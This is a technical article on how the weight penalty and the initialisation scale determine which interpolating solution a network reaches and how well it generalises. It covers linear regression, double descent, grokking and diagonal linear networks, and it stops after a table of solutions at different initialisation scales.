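# How the regularisation penalty and the initialisation of a neural network shape generalisation

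## The training objective and why the data do not settle the solution

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples with correct answers. The network is useful only if it also does well on new inputs, which is called generalisation. Generalisation depends partly on two choices the designer makes before training, the penalty on large weights and the initialisation, which is the weights' starting values. Both matter most for an overparameterised network, one with enough weights to fit its training examples in many different ways. These fits can give different outputs on inputs outside the training set, and the examples alone do not determine which fit training should reach.

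### The objective, term by term

Let w stand for the list of all the weights, and f_w(x) for the network's output on an input x. A loss function scores a single prediction. When the answers are numbers, a common choice is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer y. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f_w(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Training aims for a small average loss over all the inputs the network might meet, each counted as often as it occurs. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), Vapnik called this average the risk and explained that nobody can compute it, because the distribution that generates inputs and answers is unknown. The learner instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. To estimate the risk, researchers measure the error on examples held back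 from training, called the test error.

The penalty enters as a second term, so that training tries to make the following sum small:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much training error we accept in exchange for smaller weights. When λ = 0, the objective is just the empirical risk. The factor of ½ cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square.

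Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce this sum. The gradient ∇L(w) records how fast the empirical risk rises as each weight grows, and the algorithm moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. The step size η controls how far:

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The right-hand form shows why people also call the L2 penalty weight decay, because each step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ and then adjusts it to reduce the error. The L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent but differ under Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. In practice, each step usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

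Proofs often use gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Gradient flow is popular because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). Both methods need a starting point w(0). The standard practice is to draw the starting weights at random, and their typical size is the initialisation scale, α.

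### A surface of perfect fits

A model with two weights shows the problem. Let f_w(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training set hold one example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it perfectly, and these pairs form a line. On a new input, (1, −1), the model predicts w₁ − w₂, which can be any number along that line. For example, the weights (1, 1) predict 0, while (2.5, −0.5) predict 3. Both pairs have zero empirical risk, so each is an interpolating solution, a setting of the weights with zero, or practically zero, training error.

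The same count works for real networks. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) showed that if a network has one output, more weights P than training examples n, and an output that varies smoothly with the weights, then the interpolating solutions generically form a smooth surface of dimension P − n, if there are any. Each example imposes one equation, f_w(xᵢ) = yᵢ, which typically removes one dimension from the space of weights. The result is only generic because the equations could meet in some degenerate way, but an arbitrarily small change to the answers yᵢ rules this out. With a million weights and fifty thousand examples, the surface would have 950,000 dimensions. For a network with b outputs, each example imposes b equations, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives the dimension as P − bn.

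Whether any perfect fits exist needs a separate argument, and Cooper gives one for networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units. Cooper projects the inputs onto a direction along which they land on n distinct points, and gives each point its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that point and stays on afterwards. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so its outgoing weight can be set to produce the first answer. The second unit's outgoing weight then corrects the second answer, and so on. Real networks are usually narrower than this. *The critical locus* states the expectation, without proof, that perfect fits exist at widths far below n.

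A large surface of weights may represent only a small variety of functions, because different weights can compute the same one. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the function unchanged. Some of the surface's P − n dimensions are redundant in this way. But Cooper's construction also includes weights that fit the data equally well and compute different functions. Each hidden unit may switch on anywhere between two neighbouring points, and moving that threshold changes the function in the gap while the outgoing weights readjust to keep the fit. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) makes the general point that weights with zero loss can give different predictions on unseen inputs.

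In 1991 Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, described a "valley" of zero-error weights in the error surface and wrote that the training set holds "no information that can help us choose" among them. They concluded, in what they called folklore, that one should not expect a network with more weights than examples to generalise well. Later image networks, however, were flexible enough to fit random labels but still predicted well when trained on the true ones, even without the penalty. Something other than the training error must therefore determine which zero-error weights training reaches.

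### Two levers

The penalty changes which weights are cheapest. For any λ above zero the minimiser of the full objective is not quite an interpolating solution (unless all the weights are zero), because at a perfect fit the gradient of L vanishes and the term λw is left over, pulling the weights towards zero and slightly off the surface. As λ shrinks, the minimiser moves back. Let w* be the smallest interpolating solution and w_λ the minimiser. Since w_λ does at least as well as w* on the objective,

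L(w_λ) + (λ/2)‖w_λ‖² ≤ (λ/2)‖w*‖²

so w_λ is never larger than w*, and its empirical risk is at most (λ/2)‖w*‖², which goes to zero with λ. A vanishing penalty therefore picks out the smallest perfect fit, or one of them if several tie.

With a sizeable λ, the penalty gives up some fit in return for a simpler model, whereas with a tiny λ it does almost nothing except select among models that fit perfectly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reserves the term "regularisation" for the first effect and uses "inductive bias" for whatever produces the second.

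The initialisation also changes which solution the optimiser's path reaches first. In the two-weight model, the gradient of the empirical risk always changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so without a penalty their difference stays constant. Gradient flow ends at (1, 1) when it starts from (0, 0), and at (2.5, −0.5) when it starts from (3, 0). In the second case, the initial difference of 3 remains and becomes the prediction on the new input. Implicit bias is a training procedure's preference for some interpolating solutions over others when no penalty creates that preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the selection of one interpolating solution by the path of the optimiser.

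When both the penalty and the initialisation affect training, the point that training returns can differ from the minimiser of the objective. With λ = 0.01 in the two-weight example, the objective now has a single minimiser, at about (0.998, 0.998), which predicts 0 on the new input wherever training starts. Under gradient flow started again from (3, 0), the error on the training example has nearly settled by time 1, but the difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks only as 3e^(−λt). A run that stops at time 1 therefore predicts 2.97 on the new input, while one that stops at time 500 predicts 0.02. The starting point still strongly affects the shorter run's prediction, even though it has no effect on the minimiser.

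In this example, training for long enough solves the problem because the objective is a single bowl. This is not guaranteed for networks with hidden layers. Krogh and Hertz noted that there may be several disconnected valleys, in which case training with a small penalty can only reach the smallest point of whichever valley the path has entered. A trained model's initialisation memory is how much its test accuracy still depends on the initialisation scale, and it cannot be determined from the formula for the objective or from the training error.

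Neither the penalty nor the initialisation is guaranteed to select a solution that generalises well. If the rule behind the data in the toy example is w = (2.5, −0.5), then the smaller solution (1, 1) is the worse predictor. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling small weights "simple" is not enough to justify preferring them. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation without some assumption about the learning problem, and they treat the preference for small norms as a substantive assumption that needs its own defence.

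### Older readings of the penalty

The penalty is older than its use in neural networks. Tikhonov introduced it in 1963 for ill-posed problems, whose equations do not determine a stable answer, and Hoerl and Kennard brought it into statistics in 1970 as ridge regression. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces this history up to Krogh and Hertz. On this reading, the penalty serves to make an ill-posed problem well-posed.

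Vapnik read it as a limit on capacity, roughly the range of labellings that a family of functions can fit. Sort the networks into nested sets by the size of their weights, ‖w‖ < C for larger and larger C. When the loss is convex, minimising the empirical risk inside one of these sets is the same as minimising the penalised sum for a suitable λ. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, tried this on 600 training images of handwritten digits and compared the penalty to a spring that pulls the weights to zero, mostly in directions where the data hardly resist. For a linear classifier the best λ cut the test error from 12.7% to 6.3%. When they added products of pairs of pixels as inputs, the classifier had tens of thousands of weights, and the penalty still cut the error from 3.3% to 1.5%. They compared against a vanishing penalty, so the gain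 came from giving up some fit and not from breaking ties. (The figures may flatter the method a little, since the same test images could serve to choose λ.)

The Bayesian interpretation treats the penalty as a prior belief about the weights. If each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s², and each answer carries Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable weights given the data are those that minimise L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 2σ²/(ns²). The penalty is therefore stronger when the answers are noisier and weaker when there are more examples. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, interpreted a related penalty as a prior on the weights, and MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, used the framework to choose the size and type of weight decay. The interpretation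 applies only to the minimiser, not to the weights reached by a run that stops early. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that it also fails for the decoupled form of weight decay that modern large networks usually use.

### Initialisation as a way to make training run

For a long time, the starting weights had no comparable theory, because people chose them to make the network train at all, and quickly. If all the weights in a layer start out equal, its units compute the same thing, receive the same updates and never become different, so some randomness is necessary. The size of the weights also matters, because each layer multiplies the signal by its weights. Over many layers, the signal fades away if the weights are too small and blows up if they are too large. To keep signals at a steady size, the standard rules set the variance of the random weights according to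 the number m of inputs to each unit (2/m is the usual choice for ReLU units).

Guyon and colleagues remarked that stopping training early, from small initial weights, has effects similar to weight decay. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reported experiments in which something other than network size controlled capacity, and suggested that training itself kept some norm of the weights small. Later theorems on wide networks gave α a much larger role by showing that it can determine whether the network learns features suited to the task (the rich regime) or acts as a linear model on fixed features (the lazy regime).

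### What proofs and experiments can establish

For sufficiently simple models, a proof can identify exactly which solution training returns. In linear regression, Vardi reports, gradient flow converges to the interpolating solution nearest to its start. Such proofs assume infinitely small steps, often infinite time or infinite width, and sometimes special data, and these assumptions can change the answer. Vardi describes simple multilayer linear models in which the start has no influence on the limiting solution as training time goes to infinity, but has a crucial influence if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁰. For a single ReLU unit trained from zero on the squared loss, no non-trivial function of the weights describes which perfect fit gradient flow reaches, although that fit is at most twice as large as the smallest one. Four years later, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar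 (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, still called the understanding of nonlinear networks incomplete, particularly where they learn features.

Experiments can test the networks that people use in practice. An experimenter trains the same network on the same data several times, changing only λ or only α, and compares the test errors. The result holds for the architecture, data, optimiser and training length tested, and extending it to other settings is a guess, though sometimes a good one. Extending it to other training lengths is especially risky. In the two-weight model, an experimenter would conclude that the initialisation determines the prediction if every run stopped at time 1, but that it hardly matters if every run continued to time 500.

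## Exact results for linear regression: which solution is reached and how well it predicts

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum, f_w(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_Px_P, so it has one weight for each number in the input. The earlier two-weight model with its line of perfect fits is an example. For such models, we can calculate where gradient descent ends, how long it takes to get there and, for some kinds of data, what the test error will be.

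### Training moves only along the inputs

The gradient of the empirical risk is

∇L(w) = (2/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each term in the gradient is a training input multiplied by the current error on that example. Without a penalty, gradient descent therefore only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. The set of all sums of such multiples is called the span of the inputs. Any starting point is the sum of a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to every training input. The perpendicular part, or leftover, has no effect on the training predictions, and gradient descent without a penalty never changes it.

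Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on a single example, the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. Training can only change the weights by multiples of (1, 2). From (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), which fits because 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. From (3, −1), the model at first predicts 1, which is 4 too low. Adding one copy of (1, 2) to the weights raises the prediction by 5, so training adds four fifths of a copy and ends at (3.8, 0.6). On the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.8. The whole difference comes from the part of the starting weights perpendicular to (1, 2), which training cannot change. This part is zero for the first start and (2.8, −1.4) for the second.

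The end point is also the interpolating solution nearest to the start. Let w∞ be the end point and v any other interpolating solution. They agree on every training input, so v − w∞ is perpendicular to all of them, while the path from w(0) to w∞ lies in the span. The two displacements meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras gives

‖v − w(0)‖² = ‖w∞ − w(0)‖² + ‖v − w∞‖²

so v is farther away. In the example, (3.8, 0.6) is 1.8 from the start (3, −1), whereas (1, 2) is 3.6 away. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, state the case of a zero start, where the nearest interpolating solution is the one with the smallest norm. It holds for ordinary gradient descent as long as the steps are small enough to converge.

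The proof requires only that every step is a linear combination of training inputs. Stochastic gradient descent meets this condition because each random batch contains only training inputs. Adam does not, because its rescaling moves the weights out of the span of those inputs.

### How a penalty removes the leftover

The gradient of the empirical risk has no component along the leftover. Under gradient flow with an L2 penalty, only the penalty therefore acts on it:

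dw⊥/dt = −λw⊥, which gives w⊥(t) = e^(−λt) w⊥(0)

Within the span, both the data and the penalty change the weights. The span divides into perpendicular directions, and the weights approach their final values independently along each one, at the rate h + λ, where h is twice the average squared size of the training inputs along that direction. For the leftover, h = 0, so it shrinks at the rate λ. The example has one direction to fit, with h = 2(1² + 2²) = 10. With λ = 0.1, the distance to the final fit shrinks at the rate 10.1 and reaches a tenth of its initial value at t ≈ 0.2. The leftover shrinks at the rate 0.1 and reaches a tenth of its initial value at t ≈ 23, which takes about a hundred times as long.

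When training starts from (3, −1), the model's prediction on the new input is 3.52 at t = 1, 1.27 at t = 23 and 0.99 in the limit. The limit is slightly below 1 because the penalty also shrinks the fit a little. The prediction on the training example is 4.95 in all three cases.

This forgetting happens because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. The penalty (λ/2)‖w − w(0)‖² instead pulls them towards their initial values. Its pull on the leftover is −λ(w⊥ − w⊥(0)), which starts at zero and stays there, so the leftover does not change. With λ = 0.1, training from (3, −1) converges to about (3.79, 0.58), which predicts 3.79 on the new input, and training for longer does not change this.

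Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, works out the forgetting rate for gradient descent with momentum, where each step repeats a fraction β of the previous one. When the L2 penalty is part of the objective, the leftover shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, because momentum accumulates the penalty's gradient. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the momentum, the fraction is only ηλ. At β = 0.9, a common choice, weight decay therefore takes about ten times as many steps to forget the start for the same η and λ. The L2 penalty and weight decay therefore differ under momentum, as they do under Adam.

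Forgetting the start can also make predictions worse. Kim proves that the test error approaches its limit through two slowly decaying terms, one proportional to the size of the leftover and the other to its square. The first can have either sign, so the test error may approach its limit from below. Suppose the true rule in the example is w = (2, 1.5), which also gives 5 on the training input and gives 2 on the new one. As the prediction slides from 3.8 towards 0.99, it passes 2 at t ≈ 10, and from then on every further step away from the start increases the error. (If new inputs were always multiples of (1, 2), the leftover would affect no prediction at all and forgetting it would change nothing.)

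### The test error when inputs are isotropic

To calculate how much the leftover adds to the prediction error on average, we need to assume something about the data. The simplest assumption is that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. Let the coordinates of each input x be independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Let each answer be w*·x plus noise of variance σ², where w* is the true rule and r² = ‖w*‖² is the strength of the signal. Let γ = P/n be the number of weights per training example. We draw the starting weights at random with mean zero, so that the squared length of the starting weight vector is α² on average and each weight has variance α²/P.

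When P and n are large and γ > 1, training without a penalty ends with

test error = (1 − 1/γ)(r² + α²) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The error here is the mean squared difference between the predictions and the noise-free answers, so testing against noisy answers would add σ² to it. Hastie and colleagues prove the formula for weights that start at zero. The α² term comes from *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), where Advani and Saxe call the directions perpendicular to the training inputs the "frozen subspace".

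The formula can be derived geometrically. For isotropic inputs, the test error equals ‖w∞ − w*‖², the squared distance between the learned and the true weights. Training on noise-free answers would recover w* exactly within the span of the training inputs, so only noise causes error there. Perpendicular to the span, the weights keep their starting values, so the error is the perpendicular part of w(0) − w*. The n random inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of a P-dimensional space, leaving a fraction (P − n)/P = 1 − 1/γ of the directions perpendicular to it. On average, these directions contain the same fraction of the squared length of w(0) − w*. That squared length averages r² + α², because the starting weights are random with mean zero and independent of the rule.

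The initial weights act as a guess at the true weights w*, and training corrects that guess only where it has data. Starting at zero contributes r² to the error. A random start contributes more because its wrong values remain wherever there is no data to correct them. A start close to w* would contribute less than starting at zero.

For γ = 2, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a zero start gives a test error of 0.75, and a random start with α² = 1 gives 1.25. Always predicting zero gives an error of r² = 1, so the model with the random start predicts worse than that even though it fits its training data perfectly. With the same α², r² and σ², its error is at least 1.16 at every γ > 1. A zero start leads to the smallest interpolating solution, which is also worse than predicting zero at every γ > 1 if the noise is at least as strong as the signal.

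With more examples than weights, the leftover is zero and the starting weights do not affect the final ones. Advani and Saxe give a formula for the test error both during training and at the end, and it closely matches the errors measured in simulations with 300 weights.

### Double descent

The noise term σ²/(γ − 1) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This happens because, when the number of examples is close to the number of weights, the training inputs nearly always vary very little along some directions, and fitting the noise exactly requires large weights in those directions. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) determine two weights exactly but differ by only 0.1 in the second coordinate, so an error of 0.1 in the second answer changes the second weight by 1. With many more weights than examples, the model can spread the same adjustment over many coordinates, and the weights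 stay small.

Below γ = 1, the test error is σ²γ/(1 − γ), which also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The test error thus falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data, and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The table gives the test errors from these formulas for a model with 1,000 weights, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Training examples | Zero start, no penalty | Random start (α² = 1), no penalty | Best L2 penalty |
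|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 1.66 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| 900 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 0.43 |
| 1,100 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 900 triples the error of the model that starts from zero, because there are then almost as many constraints as weights.

Isotropic regression gives little support to the view, held by many, that double descent favours very large models. As the model grows with n and r² fixed, the error in this example reaches the minimum of its second descent, 0.75, at γ = 2, then climbs back towards 1. Small values of γ give lower errors. Hastie and colleagues do find cases where the largest models are best. In one, the answer depends on a few hidden quantities, and every input coordinate is a noisy measurement of them. Extra coordinates help average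 out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling as the model grows. Whether overparameterisation helps therefore depends on how the rule relates to the inputs.

### The best penalty and why it removes the peak

The last column of the table uses the best value of λ at each number of examples. Hastie and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the factor ½, and prove that for isotropic inputs its best strength is σ²γ/r². In the form (λ/2)‖w‖² the same penalty has

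λ* = 2σ²γ/r²

This matches the Bayesian value for a prior that gives each weight the variance r²/P. For γ = 2, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the best strength is 0.5 in their form and 1 in the other. It lowers the test error to about 0.64, from 0.75 for the smallest interpolating solution. In practice nobody knows σ² or r², but λ can be chosen by leaving out one training example at a time and predicting it from the rest. Hastie and colleagues also show that this gives the same error in the limit of large P and n.

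The minimiser does not depend on the starting weights, so the error is also 0.64 for the random start with α² = 1, provided that training runs long enough. If the penalty is centred on that start instead, even the best λ only lowers the error from 1.25 to about 1.18. The value 1.18 comes from a formula that Advani and Saxe use to estimate the effect of stopping early from a random start. Early stopping has the same weakness because it also leaves the weights near where they began.

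When training starts from zero, stopping early works almost as well as the L2 penalty. Advani and Saxe find that, in their example, the best error from early stopping is within 3% of the error with the best penalty. Ali and colleagues show more generally that gradient flow stopped at time T has at most 1.69 times the error of the L2 penalty with λ = 1/T, a result cited in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025).

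Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that the best penalty removes the peak altogether. Their proof is short. Write κ for nλ/2, and let sᵢ² be the total squared size of the training inputs along the i-th of P perpendicular directions (zero in the directions that no training input touches). For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the expected test error is the average over training sets of

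Σᵢ (κ²r²/P + σ²sᵢ²) / (sᵢ² + κ)²

The first part of each term is the signal lost by shrinking the weights, and the second is the noise that the fit lets in. Setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero gives κ = Pσ²/r². The answer is the same for every direction and for any number of examples, so a single penalty is best everywhere at once. Putting it back into the sum leaves

Σᵢ σ² / (sᵢ² + Pσ²/r²)

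An additional training example can increase the sᵢ² but never decrease any of them, so every term stays the same or falls, and more data never increases the average error. The peak disappears because the best penalty limits each direction's contribution to at most r²/P, the error from predicting zero there. Without a penalty, a direction with a very small sᵢ² contributes a very large error, σ²/sᵢ².

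With a penalty stronger than the best one, the error is higher but still never rises with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size, where the model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs and its size is the dimension of that projection. Both results assume isotropic inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that the result for more data extends to Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, but they give a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that varies with the input, where more data can raise the error even with the best penalty.

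A tuned penalty also removes most of the delay before the initialisation's influence fades. With λ = 1 in the γ = 2 example, that influence shrinks to a tenth of its original size at t ≈ 2.3. The slowest direction of the fit takes until t ≈ 1.7, so the two finish at about the same time. The delay is long only when the penalty is far below the slowest fitting rate, and for noisy data such a penalty is usually also far below the best one.

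### When the best penalty is zero or negative

For isotropic inputs, the best penalty is always positive if there is any noise. Kobak and colleagues reported in 2020 that on real data with more weights than examples, the best penalty can be negative, which rewards large weights. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) shows when the best penalty is negative.

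This is because many weak, irrelevant coordinates already act like a penalty. Suppose the training input (1, 2) has a thousand more coordinates, all tiny and random, whose squares add up to 5. The squared length of the input doubles to 10, so in the smallest weights that fit the answer 5, each weight is now half of its input coordinate. The first two weights are (0.5, 1) instead of (1, 2), and the thousand tiny weights supply the remaining 2.5 of the answer. On a new input, the tiny coordinates are different random numbers and their contributions nearly cancel, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the first two weights. Without the extra coordinates, an L2 penalty with λ = 10 would give exactly the same two weights.

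If the true rule is (1, 2), this hidden penalty is too strong, and adding an explicit λ of −10 restores the right values. The model then predicts 10 on its training example, because the tiny weights still contribute there, but it predicts correctly on new inputs. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that, in general, when noise coordinates are added, the best explicit penalty is the usual optimum minus the penalty those coordinates already supply, so it is negative when they supply more than the optimum.

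Wu and Xu prove that the best penalty is negative when P > n, the noise is low compared with the signal, and the answer depends most on the directions in which the inputs vary most. The best penalty is never negative when P < n, when the inputs are isotropic, or when the rule has no preferred direction. In the hidden-quantities model of Hastie and colleagues, it tends to zero for very large models, even when the answers contain noise. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes zero and negative optima as features of certain high-dimensional problems with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio.

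With a negative penalty, the result also depends heavily on the initialisation. When λ is negative, the part of the initial weights outside the span of the inputs grows as e^(|λ|t) instead of shrinking, and the penalised objective has no minimum in those directions. A negative penalty therefore only makes sense for gradient descent that starts from zero or another point in the span.

Wu and Xu also show that changing the shape of the penalty can work better than changing its sign. In many of their settings, the best penalty penalises weights less in the directions where the rule is strong. In one noise-free example, it achieves a lower error than the ordinary L2 penalty does at any strength, positive or negative. However, choosing this penalty requires some knowledge of the rule.

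### Grokking in ridge regression

Grokking is good test performance that arrives long after the model has fitted its training data. Researchers first described it in neural networks, but the conditions for it also exist in linear regression with a small penalty, where the model fits the training data quickly and forgets its initialisation slowly. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves a theorem for this setting that covers every stage of the process.

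Their model is linear regression on fixed features. A fixed function φ turns each input into P numbers, and training adjusts only the weights on those numbers. A set of true weights produces the answers without noise. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent with an L2 penalty. In the simplest case the true weights are all zero, so the correct answer is always 0 and training only has to remove the effect of the starting weights. The training error then falls at least as fast as (1 − ηh − ηλ)^(2t), where h here is the slowest fitting rate under their loss. With high probability, the test error stays above a constant times (1 − ηλ)^(2t). Reducing λ hardly affects the first rate but can make the second arbitrarily slow.

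For a general rule, Xu and colleagues bound two times: the last step at which the training error is above a small threshold ε, and the first step at which the test error is below a threshold c, which may be much larger than ε. The upper bound on the first time does not depend on λ, while the lower bound on the second grows as 1/(ηλ), so the gap between the two times grows without limit as λ goes to zero. For any small, fixed λ, the test error eventually falls below ε, given enough examples. Larger starting weights lengthen both times only logarithmically, because their effect decays exponentially, and weights ten times larger need only a fixed number of extra steps to decay to the same size.

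In their experiments, the measured times depend on λ, the number of examples and the size of the starting weights as predicted. The standard setting has 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴. Their bound implies that the model fits the training examples within roughly 1,500 steps. What is left of the starting weights is enough by itself to keep the test error above their threshold of 0.01 until about step 22,500.

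However, the late improvement in this experiment comes almost entirely from removing the effect of a bad initialisation rather than from learning the rule. The true weights have length 1 and each input coordinate has variance 1/1,000, so a model that always predicts zero already has a test error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. This is hard to avoid with isotropic inputs. Without noise, the smallest interpolating solution has a test error of (1 − 1/γ) times that of predicting zero, which is only 10% lower with ten weights per example. The theorem also covers features with very unequal variances, where the rule can depend mainly on a few high-variance directions and the final model can be far better than predicting zero.

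The assumption of noise-free answers is restrictive. Xu and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem and warn that, with their methods, a very small λ may entirely prevent good generalisation when no choice of weights reproduces the answers exactly. Noise is difficult to handle because the term σ²/(γ − 1) remains in the test-error formula even after the initialisation's contribution is gone.

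*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay in the model it analyses, and that the penalty can change the delay or keep the model from ever reaching a given test error. Linear regression also has a mechanism for delay without a penalty. When γ is close to 1, the training inputs hardly vary along some directions, so mistakes there add little to the training error and gradient descent corrects them slowly. New inputs do vary along those directions, so the test error stays high until the mistakes are corrected. Levi and colleagues had earlier analysed grokking in this regime, with about as many weights as examples and no weight decay, although Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier argument was not fully rigorous.

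### What fixed features leave out

In all of these results the features stay fixed throughout training, though they can be complicated functions of the input. Hastie and colleagues prove that the isotropic test-error formula also holds, for a zero start, when the features come from a layer of random nonlinear units of a certain kind. Because the features are fixed, their results apply to neural networks only in the lazy regime. Hastie and colleagues note that learning the features could significantly alter how an interpolating model behaves.

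This limits what we can infer about a network from the timing of grokking. In many explanations of grokking, the network first memorises its examples with its initial features and later learns better ones. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) from such a process, and notes that linear models with fixed features have the same delay. An experimenter who finds that halving λ doubles the delay would therefore still have to measure the features to show that the network learned any.

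Fixed features also limit how the start affects the solution. In linear regression, training reaches the interpolating solution closest to the start in straight-line distance, so a different start changes the solution but not the rule that selects it. For isotropic inputs, the test error from a zero start depends on the true weights only through r², so a target that uses one input coordinate out of a thousand is as hard to learn as a target with the same r² that uses all of them. When a model multiplies its weights together, the scale of the start can change the selection rule itself, and small starts can favour solutions that use only a few coordinates.

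## Exact results for models that multiply weights: from dense to sparse solutions

In linear regression, each input coordinate has one weight. Now let the coefficient on each coordinate be a difference of two squares,

βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ²

and let training adjust the weights w₊ᵢ and w₋ᵢ. The prediction is still β·x, so this model can represent exactly the same functions as linear regression, and the same coefficients β fit the data. What changes is how gradient descent chooses among them. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved this case exactly for every initialisation scale.

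The model is a small neural network called a diagonal linear network. Each hidden unit receives one input coordinate, multiplies it by an incoming weight and passes it on through an outgoing weight. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and their product is a square. The subtracted square allows negative coefficients. It also lets every weight start at α while every coefficient starts at α² − α² = 0. (If the weights themselves were zero, their gradients would be zero too and training would never move.)

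### How gradient flow selects the solution

Let gᵢ be the slope of the empirical risk with respect to βᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow without a penalty gives

dw₊ᵢ/dt = −2gᵢw₊ᵢ and dw₋ᵢ/dt = 2gᵢw₋ᵢ

Each weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. Write sᵢ for −4 times the integral of gᵢ over the training so far. Then w₊ᵢ² = α²e^(sᵢ) and w₋ᵢ² = α²e^(−sᵢ), which gives

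βᵢ = α²(e^(sᵢ) − e^(−sᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(sᵢ)

The slopes g are a weighted sum of the training inputs, just as in linear regression, so the vector s, with entries sᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), always lies in the span of the inputs. In linear regression from a zero start, the coefficients themselves lie in that span instead.

The next step is to find a function that has these values as its slopes. Integrating gives

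Q_α(β) = Σᵢ ∫₀^(βᵢ) arcsinh(b/2α²) db

Suppose training ends at an interpolating solution β. The slope of Q_α at β is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, and the difference between β and any other interpolating solution is perpendicular to all of those inputs. A small step from β towards another interpolating solution therefore leaves Q_α unchanged to first order. Since Q_α is bowl-shaped, β must be the interpolating solution with the smallest Q_α. Woodworth and colleagues assume that training reaches zero error. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, cite a later proof that it does whenever an interpolating solution exists.

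### Large and small starts

When α is large, b/2α² is small, and arcsinh(b/2α²) is close to b/2α². Integrating gives

Q_α(β) ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ²/(4α²)

which is the squared L2 norm times a constant. Training then returns the same solution as linear regression from zero.

When α is small, arcsinh(b/2α²) is close to log(b/α²) = 2 log(1/α) + log b for positive b. As α goes to zero, the first term grows without limit and is the same for every coefficient, so

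Q_α(β) ≈ 2 log(1/α) Σᵢ |βᵢ|

The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm. Minimising it tends to give sparse solutions, meaning that most coefficients are exactly zero.

The earlier example with the input (1, 2) and the answer 5 shows the transition. With one training example, s = νx for some number ν, so βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ), and the condition β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 determines ν.

| Initialisation scale | β₁ | β₂ | L1 norm | Squared L2 norm |
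|---|---|---|---|---|
| α → ∞ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| α = 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 5.01 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.58 | 5.89 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | 2.51 | 6.21 |
| α → 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

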